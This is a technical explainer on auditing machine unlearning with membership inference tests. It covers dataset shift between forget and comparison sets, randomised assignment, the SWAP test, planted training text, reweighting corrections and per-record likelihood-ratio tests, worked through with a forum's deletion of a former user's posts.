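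This works only if being in the training data doesn't affect whether a user makes a request. Someone who sees the model repeat her posts may be more likely to make one, which would make the groups differ again. The comparison set would also be small, because only about five of 50 requests would come from the users left out of training. The forum would have to combine requests over time or leave out more users.

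### Drawing users instead of posts

The forum should assign whole users, because a deletion request covers everything a person wrote. If it assigned posts one at a time, most users in the comparison set would also have posts in the retain set. A retrained model would learn their subjects and phrasing from those posts, which would make their comparison posts easier to predict. It would not learn the former user's subjects or phrasing in this way, because the forum deleted all of that user's posts. This difference would make d negative, which can hide a failed deletion.

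If patients withdraw consent for all their records at once, a hospital should randomly assign patients rather than individual scans. For a copyright claim over a book, the unit of assignment is the whole book, even if the attack scores short passages. Tu and colleagues similarly point out that images on the same web page probably enter a training set together or not at all.

Assigning records in larger units means fewer independent random assignments. If 50 users wrote a thousand posts, assigning by user gives only 50, so chance differences between the sets will be larger than expected from the figure of 0.013.

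### How removing shared text undoes the randomisation

The Pile's random split passes the blind test, but its training and held-out texts share many passages, so a model trained on it has already seen parts of many held-out texts. Meeus and colleagues cite measurements showing that, on average, 32.5% of the seven-word runs in the held-out Wikipedia articles also occur in the training data. The share is 76.9% for code from GitHub.

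Duan and colleagues tried to fix this with MIMIR, a benchmark built from the Pile. Its aggressive version uses the cut-off described earlier, dropping held-out texts that share more than 20% of their seven-word runs with the training data. The moderate version drops those that share more than 80% of their 13-word runs. The table shows the blind AUCs that Meeus and colleagues measured with their word-count classifier.

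| Text | Random split | Moderate removal | Aggressive removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| General web pages | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| PubMed | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| arXiv | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Hacker News | 0.49 | 0.50 | not tested |
| GitHub | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

Moderate filtering did little harm except on GitHub. So much code there is shared that the files left after filtering are mostly unusual, while the training set still contains common ones.

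The shift arises because the filter removes texts only from the comparison set. It can't be applied to the training set, since every training text overlaps completely with the training data. Suppose the forum leaves out 1% of its posts at random, then discards those with a duplicate in the training set. A left-out post with one duplicate is kept only if the duplicate was also left out, which happens about 1% of the time. Posts that people copy, such as rules and standard replies, almost disappear from the comparison set but remain in the training set.

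Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheckMIABench* that removing duplicates only within the training set also causes a mismatch, because the held-out set keeps its repeated texts. Their remedy is to remove duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it, which is impossible once a model has been trained.

When forget and comparison records are drawn at random, they are equally likely to share text with the retain set, so the overlap doesn't bias a retrained model's AUC. The overlap does make the test less sensitive, because deleting a record changes the model's predictions on it very little if the same text remains in the retain set. An auditor who wants to study distinctive records can measure how much each forget and comparison record overlaps with the retain set, then keep only those below the same cut-off in both groups. The result then applies only to records with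 little overlap.

### Using the training order as a random draw

Some developers have unintentionally made a usable random assignment by shuffling their training data. The records a model sees before a given step then come from the same distribution as those it sees afterwards. Wang and colleagues used Pythia models saved at step 97,000 of 143,000, shortly before the end of the first pass through the data. They drew members from the records seen before that step and non-members from those seen after it. Four blind methods had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505.

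A developer could test unlearning on a model saved partway through training, using records from before the save as the forget set and records from after it as the comparison set. This requires the saved model, the data and the exact training order. It tests the method only on the intermediate model, because the finished model has been trained on both groups.

### Little memory or weak attacks

Once researchers remove the shift, most attacks on pretrained language models stop working. Meeus and colleagues ran 11 attacks on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, using six kinds of text from the moderate version of MIMIR, and got AUCs from 0.47 to 0.54. Wang and colleagues ran six attacks on five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found no AUC significantly above 0.5. But their standard error was about 0.013, so they could easily have missed an average memory signal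 below about 0.09 standard deviations.

Either these models retain little about individual texts, or the attacks are poor at detecting what the models retain. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a much stronger attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained language models with 10 million to about 1 billion parameters on random halves of a pool of web text. For each record, the attack compared the audited model's loss with the losses of 128 other models, some trained on that record and some not.

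After one pass through the data, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70, depending on the size of the model. In a separate run with a 140-million-parameter model, it rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten. Both explanations therefore have some support, because a good attack can detect what a model remembers after a single pass, but the signal is modest until the model sees the records repeatedly. The experiment doesn't show how much the Pythia models remember, because it used different models and data.

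The choice of attack also matters for fine-tuned models. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), the loss attack had AUCs of 0.57 to 0.59 across three text collections, while the SPV-MIA attack had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.76. In an unlearning audit reported in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, ten attacks scored from 39.6 to 94.4.

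A weak attack cannot show that unlearning worked, even when the sets are perfectly matched. If the AUC of the forum's loss attack falls from 0.51 before unlearning to 0.50 afterwards, with 1,000 records in each set, that drop is smaller than the error expected by chance. Even if an attack clearly separates the sets on the original model and fails on the unlearned one, a better attack might still separate them.

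Even a strong attack may reveal little about one person's records. Hayes and colleagues found that many individual predictions were close to random and could flip with the order of the training batches.

### The SWAP test

Tu and colleagues use two equally large groups of records, X and Y, each once as the forget set and once as the comparison set. The developer trains a model on the retain set plus X, unlearns X, and runs the attack with Y as the comparison set. The developer then trains another model on the retain set plus Y, unlearns Y, and runs the attack with X as the comparison set.

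The attack labels each record as forgotten or never used. Its acceptance rate for a set is the share of records it labels as forgotten. Each run gives a signed difference, the acceptance rate for the forget set minus the rate for the comparison set. The SWAP test averages the differences from the two runs and takes the absolute value.

When the deletion is done by retraining, both runs train on the retain set alone, so they produce the same model apart from chance. If the attack accepts 70% of X and 40% of Y, the difference is 0.3 in the first run and −0.3 in the second, and the average is zero. Now suppose an approximate method leaves enough memory of the group it was meant to remove to raise that group's acceptance rate by 0.1.

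| Deletion by | X forgotten, Y compared | Y forgotten, X compared | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 | 0 |
| Approximate method | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 | 0.1 |

The average recovers the 0.1 and removes the difference between the groups. The signs are needed because averaging the absolute values would give 0.3 in both rows and hide the leftover memory.

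On the six invented records described earlier, the SWAP test gives 1/6 for the milder fault and 1/3 for the worse one no matter how the records are divided, so the misleading zeros don't occur.

Two independent random splits can't replace exchanging the groups if the splits overlap. Tu and colleagues prove that an attack could memorise which records have the same role in both splits and get a perfect score against any unlearning method, including retraining, without using the model. Exchanging the groups prevents this because no record keeps its role.

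The cancellation for retraining doesn't require X and Y to match, but the test is harder to interpret if they don't. Write d for the effect of the shift on the difference in acceptance rates, and m_X and m_Y for the effects of leftover memory in the two runs. The average is then

[(d + m_X) + (−d + m_Y)] / 2 = (m_X + m_Y) / 2.

If X contains the former user's posts and Y contains ordinary posts, the method could remove too little of X's influence and too much of Y's, and these errors could cancel out. Random assignment makes this less likely because the method then has to remove two groups of the same kind of posts.

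### What the second run adds and costs

Tu and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers trained on part of CIFAR-10. They deleted 10% of the training records and reported 1 minus the SWAP result for the strongest of several attacks. Retraining scored 0.993, close to the ideal of 1. The best approximate unlearning method was selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the parameters that matter most to the forget set. It scored 0.888. Doing nothing scored 0.587. Tu and colleagues attribute this fairly high score partly to weak attacks, so a middling score is not evidence of partial deletion.

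An ordinary AUC ranked the models differently. It was 0.51 after retraining, 0.62 with no unlearning and 0.76 after selective synaptic dampening, which makes the best approximate method look worse than doing nothing. The groups came from a random split and the retrained model's AUC was near 0.5, so a dataset shift is an unlikely explanation. The attacks and cut-offs used for the two measures probably matter more. Because the split was random, the experiment also doesn't show how well the SWAP test works on badly mismatched groups.

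To run the SWAP test, a developer who already has the original model needs one more full training run and one more unlearning run. Repeating the forum's short fine-tuning run would be cheap, but for a model the size of Olmo 3 the extra training could cost millions of dollars. Random variation between training runs raises the cost further, because results have to be averaged over several models. Tu and colleagues used three for each arrangement. One retraining run costs about as much as the extra training run and gives a direct reference, so the SWAP test is not a cheap replacement for retraining.

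Testing on less data can save money. When Tu and colleagues used between 10% and 100% of their dataset, the ranking of methods stayed mostly the same, but the scores changed. A method that fine-tunes only the network's last layer scored 0.13 on the smallest dataset and 0.63 on the full one. A small trial can therefore help choose a method, but its score shouldn't be used as the full-size model's score.

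### Planting text in the training data

A developer can also create records to randomise. It generates a set of distinctive texts, inserts a random half into the training data a known number of times, and keeps the other half out. Both halves come from the same generator, so any difference between them is due to chance or the insertion. The developer then uses the unlearning method to remove the inserted texts and compares the model's behaviour on the two halves.

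Meeus and colleagues tested attacks on such texts in CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose training data contained sequences generated by Llama 2, another language model. For sequences of 100 tokens, the blind AUC was 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.04. An attack that compares CroissantLLM's loss with Llama 2's had an AUC of 0.54 when the sequences appeared 10 times, 0.62 at 100 times and 0.70 at 1,000 times, where it was the best of any attack. Another attack reached 0.58 at 10 repetitions but fell to 0.46 at 100, so its higher AUC at 10 is poor evidence that the model memorized the sequences.

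Even 10 copies therefore left little that these attacks could detect. The 0.70 may also be partly due to the choice of reference model, since Llama 2 generated the sequences and is likely to be unusually good at estimating how predictable they are.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted more realistic text in the training data of language models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. They used book passages, court cases, chats, test questions and invented biographies, and randomly assigned each text to appear between zero and 256 times. Before training, they removed 7,540 documents that matched the planted texts, so that each text appeared only as often as assigned. The table gives the best AUC among four attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

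| Copies in training | Book passages | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The non-members were texts assigned to appear zero times. The attacks are only slightly better than guessing when a text appears once, and almost perfect when it appears 64 times. An auditor can use this range to measure how strongly a model must memorize a text before an attack detects it.

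### Unlearning results on Hubble

*Hubble* also supplies a reference model that few auditors could afford to train. For each of the main models with planted text, Wei and colleagues trained a standard model on the same data without that text. They split texts that had appeared 256 times into a half to unlearn and a half to keep, then tried three unlearning methods on the 8-billion-parameter model. The aim was to make the model behave like the standard model on the first half without changing its behavior on the second. The standard model can't serve as the reference for the second half because it never saw those texts either.

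None of the three methods succeeded. They all moved the model towards the standard one on the texts to unlearn, but they also damaged its performance on the similar texts it was supposed to keep. Comparing the forget set only with unseen text would not have revealed that damage.

*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami et al., 2026) reports a better result on one measure, the overlap between the model's continuation and the true text. Its method lowers the probability of the most informative tokens in each forget text and preserves the model's predictions for the other tokens. On the biographies, the overlap fell from 1.000 to 0.113, close to the standard model's 0.119. On the book passages, it fell only from 0.197 to 0.176, but there was little to remove by this measure because the standard model's overlap was 0.169. The overlap measures only reproduction of the text, and a membership attack might still detect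 the text's influence.

### Whether planted text represents real records

The former user's posts probably appeared once each, in ordinary language. The CroissantLLM sequences were less predictable than natural text, and Meeus and colleagues warn that such sequences may show a worst-case risk. A model can't learn an unusual sequence from similar texts in the retain set, so it learns the sequence almost entirely from the planted copies. This makes the memorization easier to detect, and may also make it easier to remove without damaging other knowledge. However, many repetitions may make the text harder to unlearn than a post that appeared only once.

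Wei and colleagues also tested the timing of insertion. When they inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer showed memory of them. Texts inserted only during the last quarter left more memory than the same texts spread over the whole run. The forum should therefore spread planted posts through its training data in the same way as real ones.

The planted text should also imitate real posts in length, format and subject, and some of it should appear only once. Repeated copies are still useful as a control, because they show whether the attack can detect any memorization in this model. Planting text need not harm the model. In *Hubble*, the inserted text made up at most 0.08% of the training tokens, and Wei and colleagues found no loss of general ability. They also found little interference between the different kinds of planted text.

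If the unlearning method fails on planted posts, the forum has good reason to doubt it. Success on posts planted once is evidence that the method works only if the attack could detect those posts before unlearning, and even the best attack on *Hubble* could barely detect text planted once. Success on posts planted 64 times is stronger evidence that the method can remove memorized text, but the former user's posts differ from those in content and number of copies.

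## Correct the comparison when nothing was randomised

Many audits begin after training, when it is too late to assign records at random, and involve a model too large to retrain. The auditor has the model, a forget set and some unseen records, and a blind test has shown that the forget set differs from the unseen records. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't, because doctors don't prescribe drugs at random. Statisticians have developed ways to adjust for such differences, which Even and colleagues apply to membership tests.

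### Training as a treatment

In this view, a record is like a patient, inclusion in the training data is the treatment, and the membership score is the outcome. Each record has two potential scores, Y(1) if the model trains on it and Y(0) if it doesn't. Memorisation is the average of Y(1) − Y(0), which corresponds to m in the normal model. A single model reveals only one of the two scores for each record, so the auditor has to estimate the other from different records or different models. Even and colleagues compare three ways of doing this:

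- In the multi-run regime, the auditor flips a coin for each record, trains a separate model with or without it, and scores only that record on that model. This is a randomised trial, but it needs as many models as records.
- In the one-run regime, coin flips decide which of many records go into a single training run. The random assignment described in the previous section is of this kind.
- In the zero-run regime, the auditor trains nothing and compares known members with known non-members on an existing model.

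The one-run regime introduces interference, meaning that including one record can change another's score, because both are scored on the same model. Even and colleagues prove that the loss attack still gives a reliable estimate if training is stable enough that replacing one training record barely changes either the average loss on new records or the loss on any other training record. With scores between 0 and 1 and n audited records, the change has to be well below 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 records. Some simple models meet this condition, but for neural networks the known guarantees rely on assumptions that real training may violate. In a simulation with a penalised linear model, interference made no visible difference, and both regimes gave an average AUC of 0.561.

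The zero-run regime has both interference and confounding. A confounder is an attribute that affects both a record's chance of being in the training data and the score it would have received anyway. If the forum's older posts are more likely to be in the training data and are also easier to predict, age is a confounder. The shift d is the combined effect of all such attributes on the score.

### Weighting the comparison records

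Suppose the forum has 100 forget posts and 100 comparison posts, and the only relevant difference is whether they use old or new formatting. Without training, old-style posts would score 0.7 on average and new-style posts 0.3. Training adds 0.05 to the score of either kind.

| Style | Forget posts | Their average score | Comparison posts | Their average score | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
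| Old | 80 | 0.75 | 20 | 0.70 | 4 | 80 |
| New | 20 | 0.35 | 80 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 20 |

The forget posts average 0.67 and the comparison posts 0.38, a raw gap of 0.29, almost six times the effect of training. The auditor can correct it in three steps:

1. Estimate p(x), the probability that a post with attributes x is a forget post. Of the 100 old-style posts, 80 are forget posts, so p is 0.8. For new-style posts it is 0.2.
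2. Give each comparison post the weight p/(1 − p). This is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for an old-style post and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a new-style one.
3. Average the comparison scores with these weights, and subtract the result from the plain average of the forget scores.

After weighting, the comparison posts have the same mix of styles as the forget posts. Their average is (80 × 0.70 + 20 × 0.30)/100 = 0.62, and the gap falls to 0.05, which is the amount training added. The forget posts keep a weight of 1 because the audit is about them.

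Real posts differ in many attributes at once, so the auditor uses the blind classifier to estimate p. The auditor must train the classifier on different records from the ones it weights. Even and colleagues suggest splitting the data in two, using a classifier trained on each half to weight the other, and averaging the results. To correct an AUC, the auditor counts a comparison post with weight 4 as four posts in every pairwise comparison. For the TPR at 1% FPR, the auditor sets the threshold so that the comparison posts scoring above it hold 1% of all comparison posts' total weight.

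### Predicting the score without training

The auditor can also predict Y(0) for each forget post by fitting a regression of scores on attributes, using only the comparison posts, and applying it to the forget posts. In the example, the regression predicts 0.7 for old-style posts and 0.3 for new-style ones. Its predictions for the forget posts average 0.62, and the gap is again 0.05.

The doubly robust estimator combines the two corrections. If μ(x) is the predicted score for a post with attributes x, the estimate is

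average of Y − μ(x) over the forget posts, minus the weighted average of Y − μ(x) over the comparison posts.

The second average measures how wrong the regression is on comparison posts that resemble the forget posts, and subtracting it removes that error. Suppose the regression ignores style and predicts 0.38 for every post. The first average is then 0.67 − 0.38 = 0.29. With the correct weights, the second average is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24, so the estimate is still 0.29 − 0.24 = 0.05.

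| Regression uses style | Weights use style | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.05 |
| No | Yes | 0.05 |
| Yes | No | 0.05 |
| No | No | 0.29 |

The case in the last row is a realistic danger because an auditor will probably give the regression and the classifier the same attributes, so an attribute missing from one will be missing from the other. The method therefore protects better against a badly fitted model than against a missing attribute. To correct an AUC this way, the auditor has to predict the chance that a score exceeds each possible threshold, as well as the average score.

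### How well weighting has worked

The experiments that Even and colleagues report use weighting. In three of them, a comparison without any shift provides a reference.

| Experiment | Uncorrected AUC | Corrected AUC | Reference AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, true p | 0.669 | 0.562 | 0.561 |
| Simulation, estimated p | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.561 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| White House titles, Pythia-70m | above 0.95 | close to the reference | about 0.6 |

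In the simulation, weighting with the true values of p removed the whole bias, but weighting with estimated values removed only about two thirds. A likely reason is that each simulated record had 2,500 attributes and there were only a few thousand records to learn from. The choice of model wasn't the cause, because the estimates came from logistic regression, which has the right form for the simulated shift.

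Another simulation used differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single record can affect the model much. This sets a mathematical limit on how well any membership attack can perform. The uncorrected results exceeded that limit, which memorisation alone could not cause, while the corrected results stayed below it.

The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for the CIFAR-10 experiment than the main text does. In the appendix, weighting lowers the AUC from 0.75 to 0.66, against the same reference of 0.65. In the normal model, the main text's corrected AUC understates the memory by about 14%, and the appendix's overstates it by about 7%. Both errors are small compared with the bias that weighting removed. But this was a favourable case, because the researchers had made sure that both groups contained clean and noisy pictures.

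The White House titles were a harder test because the shift between the datasets was several times larger than the effect of memorisation. The close match with the reference is encouraging, but it comes from one small model and one pair of administrations.

Weighting worked less well on measures that depend on the highest scores. In the simulation with the true p, the TPR at 20% FPR should have been about 24%. After correction it averaged 20%, the same as guessing, and its spread across runs was more than twice as wide. An auditor who relied on it would have missed the memory that the corrected AUC detected. An FPR of 1% leaves even fewer comparison records to set the threshold, so the problem is likely to be worse.

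Even and colleagues also tested a much larger model, Pythia-12b, on six kinds of text from the Pile, using non-members filtered for overlap. Weighting removed most of the apparent signal on arXiv papers, GitHub code and PubMed articles, where the shift was large. It changed the results only modestly on Hacker News, Wikipedia and general web pages. This agrees with the weak results of most attacks on random splits, but the experiment had no shift-free reference, so a correction that also removed some signal of real memorisation would have produced similar results.

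### Four ways the correction can fail

**No common support.** Weighting can give a rare kind of comparison post more influence, but it can't supply a missing kind. Suppose the forget set also contained 20 posts in a third style that no comparison post uses. The weights in the example would still be 4 and 0.25, which wouldn't look unusual, but they would add up to 100 rather than 120, the number of forget posts. The auditor should therefore compare the total weight with the size of the forget set, and look for forget posts with p close to 1.

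If some forget posts have no counterpart, the auditor can leave them out and report a result for the rest. That result does not cover the excluded posts, which may be the most distinctive and the easiest for the model to memorise.

**Unmeasured attributes.** Weighting balances only the attributes that the classifier uses. If the forum's classifier uses word counts but not quoted replies, and quoted replies raise the score, part of d remains. Using the complete text would leave nothing unmeasured, but hardly any text occurs in both sets, so there would be no common support. This is why Even and colleagues use summaries of each record, such as word counts. A more detailed summary leaves fewer differences unmeasured but makes comparable records harder to find, and no level of detail avoids both problems.

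A classifier can rank records well and still estimate p poorly. If it gives 0.9 for posts whose true probability is 0.8, those posts get a weight of 9 instead of 4. The auditor can check the probabilities on records the classifier hasn't seen. After weighting, the average of every measured attribute should also be about the same in both sets.

**Extreme weights.** When p is 0.99, the weight is 99, and a few posts can determine the whole result. Even and colleagues limit p to between 0.01 and 0.99, which caps the weights but leaves some of the shift in place. They had only 268 non-members for GitHub, and a balanced test on a fifth of the data would have used about 54 of them, so one file with a weight of 99 could outweigh all the others together.

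A useful summary is the effective sample size, (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights). The 100 comparison posts in the example have an effective sample size of 31. The table below shows what happens as the two sets become easier to tell apart. It assumes that the classifier's log-odds are normally distributed with the same spread in both sets.

| Blind AUC | Effective size of 1,000 comparison records |
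|---|---|
| 0.60 | 880 |
| 0.70 | 577 |
| 0.80 | 243 |
| 0.90 | 37 |
| 0.95 | 4 |
| 0.99 | less than 1 |

WikiMIA has a blind AUC of about 0.99 and is in the last row because almost none of its non-members resemble its members. The effective size calculated from a real sample might be larger, but only because the sample would lack the rare records that need enormous weights. Leaving years out of the attributes would also make the weights less extreme, but the articles would still describe events from different periods, and the weights would no longer correct for that confounder. Reweighting can do almost nothing to fix WikiMIA, so an auditor should replace the comparison set instead.

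### Before using weights on an unlearned model

These experiments estimate how much of its training data an ordinary model has memorised. None of them involved unlearning, so several things have to be established again before the method can support a claim about deletion.

The weights have to make the comparison posts resemble the forget set. Weights from a classifier trained to separate the forum's whole training set from the comparison posts would make the comparison posts resemble typical training posts, but the former users' posts may be unusual. The auditor should also choose the attributes before looking at any membership scores, because otherwise they could easily keep changing the list until the AUC reached 0.5.

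The definition of memorisation also changes. Even and colleagues define it by what one record adds while the rest of the training data stays the same, but a deletion removes the whole forget set at once. If the former user wrote three posts about beekeeping, a model trained without one of them can still learn from the other two, while a model retrained after the deletion can't learn from any of them.

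Side effects of unlearning are a more serious problem. Suppose the forum runs gradient ascent on the deleted beekeeping posts, and the model becomes equally bad at predicting beekeeping posts it has never seen. Weighting gives those unseen posts most of the influence because they resemble the deleted ones. The corrected gap would be close to zero, even though both groups would have much higher losses than under a retrained model. The stability results don't rule this out, since they concern ordinary training, not a procedure that deliberately raises the loss on chosen records.

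The auditor should therefore repeat the earlier checks with the weights included. The corrected AUC should be close to 0.5 on a retrained model, even a small one, and clearly higher on the original model. If it is not clearly higher on the original, the correction may be removing evidence of memorisation along with the effect of the shift. If the procedure fails either check, its result on the unlearned model means little.

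### Sampling close to the cutoff

An auditor can also look for records that need less correction. Meeus and colleagues borrow regression discontinuity design from economics. To study a welfare programme with an income limit, economists compare people just below the limit with people just above it, because the two groups are otherwise much alike. Similarly, an auditor can compare records from just before the training cutoff with records from just after it.

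Meeus and colleagues tested this with OpenLLaMA, using arXiv papers from February 2023 as members and papers from March 2023 as non-members. Their blind classifier had an AUC of 0.534 (standard deviation 0.027), compared with 0.69 when the members came from all earlier years. Membership attacks also performed close to chance.

The remaining difference is large enough to affect the TPR at 1% FPR. Das and colleagues found single words that were more common in the February papers, such as "pre-registered" and "speaker-dependent". Labelling a paper a member if it contained any word on their list identified 2.7% of members at an FPR of 1%. The best membership attack, which had access to the model, identified 2.5%. The method therefore seems adequate for a rough comparison of averages, but a TPR of 2 or 3% would not be evidence of memorisation.

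It also needs an accurate cutoff date and many records from before and after it. ArXiv receives more than 10,000 papers a month, but few other sources grow that fast. Meeus and colleagues give crime novels as an example of one that would be too slow. The cutoff is usually earlier than the model's release, and Eichler, Champeil and colleagues (2024) say in *Nob-MIAs* that the dates developers declare are often wrong.

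The forum knows its own cutoff exactly, but if the 1,000 posts it has to delete are spread evenly over six years, only about 14 of them date from the final month. The comparison would be fair for those 14 but would leave the other 986 untested.

### Matching records after the fact

Eichler and colleagues propose two ways to choose better-matched sets from existing collections of members and non-members. One matches text overlap. It takes a random sample of the members and calculates what percentage of each text's n-grams also occur in the remaining members. It then builds the non-member set by repeatedly adding the document that brings the set's distribution of these percentages closest to that of the sampled members. Closeness is measured by the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

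Matching avoids the problem with MIMIR's fixed cut-offs because it keeps common and rare kinds of text in similar proportions. The forum could use the same procedure, with the retain set as the reference for both the forget posts and the comparison posts.

However, other attributes can still differ after one is matched. Eichler and colleagues tested their methods on Project Gutenberg books with OpenLLaMA and Pythia, and concluded that removing the known biases was not enough. Their other method therefore trains several blind classifiers on part of the data, then selects members and non-members from the rest, choosing those to which all the classifiers give probabilities closest to 0.5.

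On sets built with their approach, the AUC of the best of six attacks was 14.3% lower than on randomly sampled sets, and its TPR at 10% FPR was 40% lower. Most attacks performed close to chance, as they had in earlier work on properly randomised data. This is reasonable evidence that the selection removes much of the shift, but not proof, because selecting ambiguous records could also lower the scores of attacks that detect real memorisation.

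The selected sets are hard to separate only for the classifiers used to select them. LAION-MI was built on a similar principle, but searching for rare characters still separated its members from non-members. Meeus and colleagues object more generally that it is difficult to remove the known biases completely, avoid creating new ones and measure those that remain.

The second method has a further problem for unlearning, because it keeps at most a quarter of the available members, and those are the ones that look least like typical members. A researcher comparing attacks can accept that, but the forum has to delete all 1,000 posts. It can choose freely among comparison posts, but each forget post it drops from the evaluation narrows the claim it can make. Weighting avoids this because it keeps the whole forget set, as long as there is common support.

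### Generating the comparison records

If no suitable unseen records exist, an auditor can try to create them. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) do this in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* for dataset inference, which tests whether a model trained on a whole collection of texts. Maini and colleagues developed this test for language models. It combines many membership scores and compares the collection with texts the author has kept private, such as unpublished drafts.

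Zhao and colleagues first show how hard it is to find good private texts. They collected one blogger's posts, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of them. They tested two groups of posts not used in training. In all five versions of the experiment, the test wrongly flagged one group as training data (p ≤ 0.002). A small neural classifier could barely tell the groups apart (AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59).

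Zhao and colleagues attribute the false positives to differences in topic between posts, which grew as they took more passages from each post. The test may also have treated passages from the same post as independent, which would make chance differences look significant.

Asking a chatbot to rewrite the forget posts is not a good solution. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase texts, a word-count classifier separated the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.762, and the neural classifier reached 0.990. Words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" were much more common in the paraphrases.

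Their own method cuts the author's texts into short pieces, shuffles them, and uses some to train a generator to continue a text from its opening. The generator then writes new endings for the remaining pieces, and these endings serve as the comparison texts. They stay close to the originals in subject and style because they continue the author's own openings.

Generated text still differs somewhat from human text, so Zhao and colleagues adapt PANORAMIA's correction and count only what the membership scores add to what a classifier can tell from the text alone. They report that the complete method detects real training data with few false positives, but like PANORAMIA, it depends on a strong text classifier.

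Training a generator on the forget set causes two more problems for a deletion audit. The generator may reproduce phrases from the deleted posts, in which case the comparison texts would no longer be independent of them. The forum would also be training a new model on posts that their author has asked it to erase, and would have to delete that model and its output afterwards.

Replacing names and facts is simpler. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026), the paper on auditable unlearning whose MUSE results came up earlier, does this with TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. It replaces the names and details in the forget-set questions with those of other invented authors absent from the training data. The new questions keep the style and length of the old ones.

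Tiwary and colleagues also check the result on a retrained model, which few designers of comparison sets do. That model's AUC should be 0.5, and the 95% confidence interval included 0.5 for models of three sizes when the forget set was 10% of the data. An interval can include 0.5 because the sets match or because the sample is small, so its width matters too. Their leakage score nevertheless sets the retrained model's AUC to exactly 0.5. It also gives the best possible score to any AUC below 0.5, even though they point out elsewhere that an attacker could reverse the ranking.

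The check covers only the score they used, which measures whether a model's answers look abnormal, for example because they are refusals or repetitive. It doesn't show that the swapped questions would match on a loss-based score, since an unusual invented name could raise the loss without making the answer look odd.

Swapping is also easier in TOFU than on a real forum. Every TOFU author is fictional, so one set of details is as plausible as another. In the former user's posts, the details depend on one another. If the forum changed the region in a post about her bees but not the flowering dates, the post might no longer make sense, and that alone could make it harder for the model to predict.

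## Compare each record with itself across models

Most of the comparisons so far have been between the former user's posts and someone else's, real or invented. The forum can instead compare each of her posts with itself by fine-tuning many models, some of which train on the post and then unlearn it while others never train on it. Every model scores the same text, so the shift d drops out, and her subject and style can't explain a difference between the two groups' losses.

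A single retrained model allows this comparison, but it gives only one loss for each post, and another retraining run would give a different one. Retraining many times shows how much the loss varies by chance alone.

### A likelihood ratio for one post

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapted a test that Carlini and colleagues had developed for ordinary membership inference. For one record, it works as follows:

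1. Draw a training set that includes the record, and train a model on it.
2. Unlearn the record, and note the unlearned model's score for it.
3. Train another model on the same set without the record, and note that model's score.
4. Repeat with new training sets, then fit a normal curve to each of the two collections of scores.
5. Score the record on the audited model, and divide the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.

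A ratio above 1 means the score is more typical of models that trained on the record and then unlearned it. The score can be the loss. For image classifiers, Hayes and colleagues use log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label.

Suppose the losses on the former user's post average 1.6 on the unlearned models and 2.0 on the models never trained on it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. Its loss on the audited model is 1.7. This is 0.5 standard deviations from the first average and 1.5 from the second, so the likelihood ratio is exp((1.5² − 0.5²)/2), or 2.7. If both histories were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the audited model was once trained on the post is 2.7/3.7, or 0.73.

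Over many audited models, this test would be right 84% of the time. Suppose instead that the forum used one threshold for all posts, and that the posts' typical losses on models that never saw them varied with a standard deviation of 1. Differences in difficulty between posts would then hide most of the signal. With the same degree of memorization, the forum would guess correctly only 58% of the time, even if the forget and comparison posts were perfectly matched.

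The reference models also give each post its own false-positive rate. Only 1% of models that never saw this post would give it a loss below about 1.53. The test also detects overshooting, because an average loss of 2.4 after unlearning is as easy to distinguish from the reference average of 2.0 as an average of 1.6.

However, a normal curve can fit badly because unlearning may produce scores that are skewed or form two clumps. For one picture, Hayes and colleagues got 50.1% accuracy with normal curves and 55.6% with smoothed curves that followed the actual scores.

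### Failures that population tests missed

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. They made 40 unlearned versions of each classifier, 10,240 in all, and each version had to forget 200 random pictures from one class. Half of these models served as references, usually called shadow models, and the other half as targets. For each picture in the class, the researchers had scores from 128 reference models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

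They compared the per-record test with a population attack, which applies one rule to all records. Both were right more than 85% of the time before unlearning. After unlearning with either of the two best methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 60%, but the per-record test's stayed above 70%. An evaluator who ran only the population attack would have thought that the methods had removed most of the detectable memory. The gap may be smaller for better classifiers, since the ones tested were right on only 73% of new pictures and had probably memorised a lot.

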